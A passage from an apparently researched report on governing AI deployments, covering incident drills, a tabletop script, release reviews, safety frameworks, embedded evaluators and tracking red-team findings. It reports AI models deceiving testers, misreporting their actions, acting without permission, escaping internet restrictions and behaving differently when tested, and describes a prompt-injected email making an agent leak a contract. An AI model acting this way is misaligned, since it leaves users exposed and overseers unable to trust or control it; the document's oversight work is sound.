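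The organisers built this dependence into the scenario, which made the finding likely. One of their partners was the UK AI Security Institute, whose job is to provide this kind of independent assessment. But the problem is real. A firm that buys the model for its email agent will also have to rely on its supplier to say whether other customers have had the same failure, and it should use its contract to secure that information.

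### Incident drills and strategy games

A drill rehearses the practical side of a response, such as whom to call, what to tell them and which procedure to follow. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held an early drill for AI incidents in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office working through a simulated cyberattack on an AI system. One benefit was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies, and the companies learned whom to contact in government.

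*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how CISA used a second exercise to test a draft of its playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. This order makes sense because the first exercise shows people what a plan has to cover, and the second shows whether they can use the plan once it is written. Once the software firm has a shutdown procedure, it should hold a short drill in which the duty manager switches off a test copy of the agent while someone times the shutdown.

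Some events called tabletop exercises do not rehearse a response. On 27 April 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day. In the scenario, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could react, and the executives had to identify existing AI tools that could help. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article by the Army's own press office on EIN Presswire, reports that the general in charge of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. The meeting may well have been useful, but the executives' companies sell AI tools, so they were unlikely to conclude that the Army needed fewer of them.

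Strategy games last longer, and the players' choices affect what happens next. In the original tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop AI that could transform society. Each turn, a team invents two policy actions and decides what research to pursue, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some of its moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each. The game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

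The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a similar exercise in which each 30-minute round represents a few months and one player plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role and rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. He points out that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). Better facilitation can't solve this problem, because no player can show what plans a much more capable system would produce.

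A strategy game suits people who need to understand how several organisations could affect one another over years. A two-hour exercise or a drill will be more useful for preparing to handle an email agent that leaks information.

### What a game can show

A scenario exercise can show that a plan is missing. If a firm's managers can't name the person authorized to switch off an AI agent during a simulated leak, the firm has a real gap in its plans, even if that leak is unlikely. Good performance is weaker evidence that the firm is prepared, because participants have a clear briefing and all the right people in the room, and they might have neither if a real leak happened on a Friday evening.

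Games can also reveal assumptions that people didn't know they disagreed about. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND's "Viral Uplift" scenario, in which a laboratory accident releases a virus designed with AI. Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. If a government hasn't settled this question, its departments may work from different answers.

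A game can't predict events, even if it keeps producing the same outcome. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". In Intelligence Rising, technology companies generally end up in a race, and often neglect safety in private while stressing it to governments. But the designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, and the later online version has formal victory conditions for each team. The races may show how people behave under those rules, but they are poor evidence that real companies will do the same.

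In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, the three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also swapped experiences regularly, so their impressions aren't independent. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk.

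Robot Insurgency has a milder version of the problem. Its designers deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the second turn establishes that AI agents carried out the attack, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted better ways to fight rogue AI. The designers also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants were bound to ask for it. Participants also realised that the best response to one attacker would rule out the best response to another. This result is more informative because they worked it out for themselves.

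Before the first run, organisers can list the findings they expect, then publish the list with the report. This helps readers judge which findings are products of the scenario, because a finding that wasn't on the list is less likely to be one.

Repeating an exercise makes its results less dependent on any one participant, but it can't correct a mistake in the scenario. The Viral Uplift scenario had ten runs with 119 participants, and all ten groups responded to the same basic story. Testing a finding in different scenarios helps more. Slow attribution, for example, was also a problem in the Societal Warfare games, in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI before the crisis turns into physical attacks. However, Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on all three scenarios, and the finding would be more convincing if a team with different assumptions reached it too. It has some support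 from a real case in July 2026, when Hugging Face didn't know at first who had broken into its systems.

Selective publication could also make the published results unrepresentative. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of simulations, but the reports on these three scenarios cover 21 runs. Readers can't check whether the others produced similar results.

The most promising reply is to change one condition and compare the results. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may be able to trace the attack quickly, or may have a prepared playbook to criticise. If participants still can't agree on a response once they know who attacked, identifying the attacker was not the main obstacle. The firm could similarly give one group a draft shutdown procedure and another group none.

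Software might make it practical to run a scenario more often. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against characters simulated by language models. This could help an organiser find holes in a scenario before taking up participants' time. It can't replace those participants, though, because an exercise with a simulated manager doesn't test whether the real manager knows the shutdown procedure.

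### A two-hour script

The software firm holds its exercise before releasing the agent. The head of operations, product manager, lead engineer, security engineer, lawyer, personnel officer and office administrator play themselves, and the supplier's account manager plays the client. The outside security tester facilitates because none of the participants is her boss. The test engineer takes notes.

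The firm wants to know who can switch the agent off, how long that takes and what the client hears that evening. It sets two targets in advance: someone gives the order to switch the agent off within ten minutes of the end of the first briefing, and a message to the client is agreed by the end of the first turn. The scenario assumes that the repaired agent checks the addresses on attachments but not what it pastes into the text of a reply.

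| Minutes | Step | What the facilitator says or does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Opening | "This is an exercise. Don't contact anyone outside this room. We're looking for gaps in our procedures, and I'm not grading anyone." Hands out paper marked "exercise" |
| 8–12 | First briefing | "It is Friday, 17:40, in the third week of the pilot. A client calls to say our agent has emailed her contract to another company. The sent folder shows the same text in replies to 40 clients. We don't know why. It could be an attack, a careless instruction or yesterday's update to the model." |
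| 12–16 | Private writing | "Write down the first thing you would do, and the name of the person who can switch the agent off." Collects the cards |
| 16–40 | Discussion | Reads out the names on the cards. "Who can do it now? With which login? What else stops working?" |
| 28 | Inject: the decision can't wait | "The agent has sent three more replies since this meeting began." |
| 33 | Inject: a key person is missing | Hands the lead engineer a card: "You are on a plane. Please stop talking until Monday." |
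| 40–45 | First decision | "Is the agent on or off? Who decided? What exactly do we tell the client tonight?" The account manager responds as the client |
| 45–50 | Second briefing | "It is Monday, 09:00. The log shows that an email from outside told the agent to include the contract. The model's supplier writes that it has found no fault in its service. A journalist has called." |
| 50–54 | Private writing | "What would you now do differently? What do you still need to know?" |
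| 54–85 | Discussion | "Which facts do we have only from the supplier? How could we check them? Whom do we have to notify, and by when?" |
| 70 | Inject: the harm may be permanent | "One recipient competes with the client and refuses to delete the contract." |
| 78 | Inject: pressure to restart | "The pilot department has 300 unanswered emails and wants the agent back by noon." |
| 85–90 | Second decision | "What has to be true before we restart the agent, and who signs?" The note-taker reads the answer back |
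| 90–110 | Debrief | "When did you first need something we didn't have? Which decision would you change? What could we have done last month?" Everyone answers, starting with the most junior person |
| 110–120 | Actions | The group chooses up to three gaps. Each gets an owner and a date before anyone leaves |

In the invented session, the seven staff members' cards name four different people, and two cards just say "IT". Only the lead engineer has the right login, which becomes a problem when the scenario puts him on a plane. The group orders the shutdown 28 minutes after the first briefing, and the security engineer then admits that she would have to look up how to do it.

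The after-action report records the gap: "Nobody has authority to switch the agent off, and only one person is able to. The target was 10 minutes and the actual time was 28. The head of operations will name a duty manager and a deputy, and the lead engineer will write the procedure and give both of them access. This work is due before the release decision. To test the fix, the deputy will switch off a test copy without help."

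## Governance reviews

The software firm knows that a fake IT notice fooled its email agent, that the lead engineer has repaired the fault, and that staff needed 28 minutes to order a shutdown in the scenario exercise. It must now decide whether to give the agent to real users in a release review, which covers one version of one system. In later periodic reviews, reviewers check whether the organisation's controls still work across everything it has in use.

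### From evidence file to decision

The product team assembles the evidence file, because it knows where everything is. The file should contain the impact assessment, the status of each condition from the design review, the red team's report and retest, the after-action report, and a list of what nobody has tested. The people deciding probably need that list most, but a team hoping to launch is more likely to omit it than anything else in the file.

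Each claim should come with a note on what kind of evidence supports it. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both can be true, because faster individual work may not speed up the whole company by as much, but a decision-maker who saw only the first figure could overestimate the company's overall speedup.

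Someone who didn't produce the evidence then challenges it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this step for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal could achieve by doing the same. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, a practice that every review should copy.

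An engineer from the firm's billing product reads the file on the email agent. The repaired agent resisted all 40 repeat attempts, but she points out that only 20 of them used the disguise, so it could still fall for the disguised message up to 14 per cent of the time. She also asks whether anyone has tried to make the agent paste a file's text into a reply instead of attaching it. The scenario exercise had assumed this weakness, but nobody had since tested whether it was real.

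The reviewers now make a recommendation. They need options besides yes and no, since a limited release or a short delay for one more test will often be better than either. They should write the recommendation before they hear what the decision-maker wants.

One named person should then decide and give reasons, especially if they depart from the recommendation. When a committee decides jointly, sometimes nobody feels responsible for the decision. At the software firm, the head of operations has already promised the savings from the agent, so the managing director decides instead.

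Anyone who disagrees should write the objection in their own words, with a prediction if possible, and the decision-maker should answer it. If the predicted harm happens, the firm can check whether it overlooked a good argument or knowingly took the risk. The conditions for reopening the case should be specific enough that people can tell without a meeting whether one has been met.

| Field | Entry in the firm's invented record |
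|---|---|
| Version | Release candidate 5 |
| Not tested | Whether an outsider can make the agent paste a confidential file into a reply |
| Still open | The duty manager and deputy can switch the agent off, but the lead engineer hasn't finished the written procedure |
| Recommendation | Release to one department with outside sending disabled. The security engineer and personnel officer agree; the lawyer does not |
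| Decision | The managing director accepts the recommendation, because a leak can't reach a client by email while outside sending is off |
| Dissent | Lawyer: "A colleague can still receive someone's sick note. I expect this within three months, and on a Friday evening nobody will know the procedure" |
| Reply | The personnel officer will check a sample of internal messages each week. The procedure is due in ten days, and the agent goes off if it is late |
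| Reopen | Before anyone enables outside sending; if one confidential message reaches the wrong person; on any change of model; otherwise in three months |

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The largest developers set out these roles in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The internal roles below come from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its own, so some details may have changed.

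| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | What the board sees | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The teams that tested the model report their results, and colleagues comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose directors, receive the report and decision before a release goes ahead | METR has reviewed sections of the company's Risk Reports |
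| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders | The chief executive or someone he designates | A Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Outside groups test some models before release |
| Google DeepMind | Teams prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body; the framework gives several councils as examples | No defined role | Outside experts, where the company thinks it appropriate |

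OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group dates from its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Separating the group's advice from the decision makes it harder for the chief executive to overrule the safety staff without anyone noticing. But the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are also responsible for revenue, so neither company fully separates the decision from the pressure to launch. So it matters a lot whether the board hears about a decision in time to stop it. Google DeepMind's councils spread responsibility more widely, but an outsider can't easily tell who would be accountable for a bad release.

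The AI safety organisation SaferAI made a similar complaint about the whole industry in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies left it unclear who had the final say or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

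The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best available practice on each criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, where the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

SaferAI based its criteria on an earlier proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, which combines established practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation with newer ones from AI companies. It is debatable whether AI companies should already meet such a standard. The scores are also based on documents rather than behaviour, so a company might review releases carefully and still score badly. The gap between the median score and the best practice is harder to excuse, because other AI companies had already adopted the missing commitments.

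### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was meant to run in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool Codex, and to do complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day.

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also said that this was not the model that had got around internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release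 over safety concerns*).

The Journal reported that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always disclose its actions accurately, and sometimes continued with a project without asking permission. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. It also says the model tried to use external tools unsafely, but attributes this claim only to "other reports".

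Jain also said the model had improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. This persistence may be part of the same problem, because an agent that keeps trying is also more likely to do things its user hasn't allowed. If OpenAI had averaged all its test results, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss in obedience. A release review therefore needs a separate minimum score for each serious risk.

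The decision is good evidence that a release review can end in a refusal even at an awkward time, here the day before OpenAI's developer conference. It is weaker evidence that the company's framework works as written, because the press accounts don't identify who recommended the refusal, who made the final decision, whether anyone objected or whether the board's committee saw the evidence. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that the company gave no new date. Some headlines called the release paused and others called it scrapped. Without published conditions for reopening the case, nobody outside the company could tell which was right.

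A company that decides not to release a model still needs to review separately whether employees may use it, because an unreleased agent can do harm through the company's internal systems.

### Periodic reviews

A control can stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. The email agent's duty manager might leave the firm, or users might complain until someone switches off the approval prompts. Because no launch depends on a periodic review, people can be more honest about such problems, but the meeting is also easier to cancel.

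*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH assessed AI governance at a multinational. The company had more than 50 business units, which made their own decisions about AI. A central charter on responsible AI applied to all of them, but the company was still developing a way to check whether they followed it.

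The team worked in waves because it couldn't examine everything at once. It began by mapping existing policies and roles. The company then chose algorithms that were risky or widely used, such as those for recommending products and forecasting sales. For each algorithm, the team investigated nine subjects, including privacy, fairness, reliability and accountability. It compared staff accounts with internal documents, and shared its conclusions along the way so that the company could act on them before the year-long project ended.

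Halfway through, the team switched from interviews to written answers, with interviews used only to clarify them. This let more people in more places contribute. Written answers also give a reviewer something to check, though local managers have more time to polish them.

The team found that units interpreted the central guidance differently, struggled to apply its principles in daily work, and were inconsistent about who was accountable for risks. More than half of the company's AI systems were developed jointly with the centre. This could make reviews more efficient, since one fix may help several units, but each unit may also assume that someone else has checked the shared system. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose common minimum standards and a central advisory team, with each unit deciding how to meet the standards.

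Five of the paper's nine authors worked for LVMH, and the company chose which systems to assess. The project also left out systems bought from other companies, which a business unit may understand least. It was designed for learning rather than as a full audit, so it can't show that reviewing in waves reduces harm. Waves are still a sensible choice for an organisation with hundreds of systems, provided that it adds a few systems at random, because otherwise managers will learn which ones never get reviewed.

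The software firm has only one agent, so it can check every important control each quarter. A reviewer from another department should test the controls rather than ask whether they work. She can send a test copy of the agent a new version of the fake IT notice, have the deputy switch the copy off without help, and check who can still change its permissions. She should also look at how quickly users approve messages, to see whether they still read the prompts.

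### Outsiders who check the evidence

An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that examines the developer's system, evidence or procedures. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of external review: outside laboratories can run their own tests, experts can review the company's methods, as they did for gpt-oss, and specialists can try realistic tasks and judge how much the model helps. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result.

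Control over publication may matter more than payment. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it reviewed and approved what assessors published, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. Its sample contract also treated the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. An assessor who found a serious flaw before launch would therefore have needed the company's permission to tell the public.

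METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much the terms of a review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The review can show whether the report's argument is coherent, but not whether Anthropic left out inconvenient data.

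The second review went much deeper. Anthropic had set a threshold, the point at which AI would speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It planned to make its models harder to steal and monitor everything inside its AI development by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, the company believed its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR spent 11 weeks checking this, with access to internal test scores, training data and employees.

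In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes values below and above 2, the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed it.

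This disagreement is useful because Anthropic had committed to a threshold that someone else could try to measure. But METR published late, on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. A safeguard that depends on early warning needs a quicker check, even if the first result is rough.

Readers can't fully check METR's answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is more convincing than embarrassment would be, since rapid development was the risk under review. METR could at least publish its main conclusions, list the important evidence it couldn't discuss and explain how the redactions affected its findings.

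### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted this. Evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model might have been in use inside the company for months. Testing the final version also reveals little about whether the company's monitors work, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

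The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

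Anthropic began its main arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

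| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and open conversations with staff; no customer data, privileged legal material or, in general, details of model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
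| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Nothing about models used only inside the company |

Anthropic seems to have come much closer to its promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the agreement is narrower in scope than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire, the fourth organisation, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to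 contract work but welcomes the programme overall.

Access to staff is one of the main points of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators need to talk to employees to discover what they have missed. At OpenAI, Apollo's team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Von Arx also pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen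 the arrangements over time.

Employees also have to feel safe talking, because an approved list won't help if the people on it keep quiet. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One former employee wrote that his old colleagues were now afraid to speak.

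Payments and other business ties can weaken evaluators' independence even when they have good access. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund such work or what evaluators should be able to see. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and temporary office space. This removes one conflict of interest, but few organisations could afford to work that way for long.

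Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes there if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. Others should copy this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions, and a direct route to people who can overrule the chief executive makes the findings more likely to do so. The software firm can do something similar at almost no cost by letting its outside security tester send her report straight to the managing director, with a list of anything she asked to test and couldn't.

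### Legal duties and the White House accord

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and submitting a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for outside evaluators in most cases and a review of the framework at least once a year.

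California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but according to SaferAI's assessment, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. This ambiguity could encourage companies to publish vague commitments. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code.

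From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois SB 315 may require developers to hire an outside auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its embedded evaluators towards the evaluator pledge. A company that chose a friendly evaluator and gave it little access could arguably still claim to have kept that pledge.

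Most of these duties fall on companies that train the largest models, so they don't apply directly to a firm that buys a model for its email agent. The firm should still ask its supplier for the published framework and the latest outside review, and put both in the evidence file before the managing director decides.

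## Turning findings into changes

The managing director has released the email agent to one department, and the firm now has a backlog of 40 findings from the red team, the scenario exercise and the release review. They range from the disguised IT notice to an old job title in the agent's signature. For each finding, someone has to make a change or openly decide to make none.

### From finding to permanent test

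Each finding needs a deadline and one named owner with the authority and time to make the change. The tester who found the problem is usually a poor choice because she can't change the product. The deadline should depend on the severity rating and on what the finding blocks. A weakness that only matters when the agent writes to outsiders can wait until someone wants to enable sending messages to them, provided the register records this condition.

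The owner makes the repair, and someone else retests it. The retester first repeats the original attack from the same starting state, then varies the wording in case the repair blocks only the original message. She also checks that the agent still does its ordinary work.

Passing a retest only shows how one version behaved on one day. The firm should therefore keep the attack as a permanent test and run it before every release and after every change of model. Software engineers call this a regression test, because it catches old faults that come back. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving the goal of the attack, the sequence of messages, the context, the reason the result counted as a failure, and the versions of the system and of any AI tools used in the test. Without those records, nobody could tell whether a later pass came from a safer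 agent or a more lenient AI judge.

Permanent tests become less informative over time, because developers learn to pass them and attackers invent new methods. The tests help keep earlier fixes from being undone, but the firm still needs new red-team exercises.

### Tracking at one e-commerce platform

Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One, a compliance lead, tracks findings through tickets in a task-tracking system, quarterly reports and an outside company's AI governance platform. Another, a programme manager, is responsible for the red-teaming protocols, reports to leadership on the state of red-teaming and regularly reviews whether any controls are failing.

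Separate records suit different readers, since an engineer needs the ticket and an executive will probably read only the quarterly report. But the records can become inconsistent, such as when a finding's ticket is closed in one system while its risk is still open in another. Giving each finding the same number in every record makes these inconsistencies easier to spot.

The practitioners also tried a prototype auditing system the researchers had built. The compliance lead asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a repair "to reproduce the same conditions". The programme manager described a similar cycle for higher-risk systems, in which her teams test, fix, rerun and compare.

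The compliance lead, a risk lead and the programme manager disagreed about which findings to handle first. The compliance lead would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were, and the risk lead looked at severity before frequency. The programme manager started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. The answer helps identify who should fix the failure, because the software firm can add a filter itself but may need its supplier to change the model. The firm should agree on an order of priority before the findings arrive, so that the order doesn't depend on who reviews them.

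Four people connected to one platform can't show how other companies track findings, and the interviews didn't measure how many findings led to repairs.

Another part of the study shows how inflated findings could enter the register. Seventy-one students attacked a shopping chatbot with and without AI tools that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports. With the tools, they rated 133 of 310 exchanges (43 per cent) as high or critical severity, compared with 14 per cent without them. But the students reported that only 51 of those 310 attacks succeeded, so at least 82 of the severe ratings were for attacks they said had failed. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. If the firm's testers use such tools, someone should check each finding before it gets an owner and a deadline.

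### Why 70 per cent is really 55

The firm's engineers have marked 28 of the 40 findings as fixed, so the product manager reports that 70 per cent are closed. The test engineer then retests all 28 and only 22 pass, so the correct figure is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

In this invented case, three of the six failed repairs block only the exact message in the report. Two work in the test copy but never reached the released version, and one stopped working when the supplier updated its model. The engineer used "fixed" in good faith to mean that she had finished her change, but the managing director took it to mean that the problem was gone.

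Removing findings from the total can also make the rate misleading. If the firm removed eight findings because it didn't intend to fix them, its rate would rise to 22 out of 32, or 69 per cent, without any new repairs. Findings that the firm decides not to fix should therefore stay in the total, with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

The pass rate for the worst problems could be lower than 55 per cent. If five of the 40 findings are severe and only two of those pass a retest, the firm has dealt with only 40 per cent of the severe findings. A quarterly report to leadership should list the severe findings individually and then give the status of all 40: "Of 40 findings, 22 passed a retest and six failed. The head of operations has accepted the risk of eight. Four are open, one of them past its deadline."

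### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Recording findings in a register doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. One such recommendation was enough for an auditor to be counted, so the figure is not the share of all recommendations that went unimplemented.

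Ren and colleagues studied how organisations weaken the work of red teams. They interviewed 17 people in China, including company employees, contractors, product managers and university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The study describes three patterns.

Organisational resistance occurs when an organisation refuses to make the large change needed to fix a serious weakness its red team has found. One reason is that red-teaming can start too late. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described exercises just before release, when a redesign would be expensive. One tester's team worked on an AI weather-forecasting system. The leaders at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and thought of using them to promote the product. But when the team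 broke into the system and paused its sensors, exposing a flaw in the basic design, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

Organisational inertia limits what a red team finds by discouraging a thorough search. One interviewee explained that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack where the developers expect it. A manager told another team not to bother with attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed those weaknesses. The team could have checked this by retesting.

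The researchers use "mediocracy" to describe an organisation that accepts the findings but removes only the worst harms, often just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which left other harms unexamined. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. She thought this would let it escape the regulator's attention without making the product worse for customers.

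A firm can spot resistance in its register when serious findings pass their deadlines. Inertia is harder to detect because the list is short and the engineers close everything on time. To look for it, the firm can ask an outsider to spend a day on a product with suspiciously few findings.

Red teams had little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior testers met more resistance to their findings. At one company, after men found testing AI-generated pornography distressing, managers gradually assigned all of that testing to women.

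Ren and colleagues heard mainly from testers, and a manager might have had a good reason to stop an attack that switched off sensors. They also recruited some interviewees through others, and five interviewees worked at universities. The interviews are good evidence that these patterns occur, but not of how common the patterns are. There were also exceptions. For example, a company developing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress.

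### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

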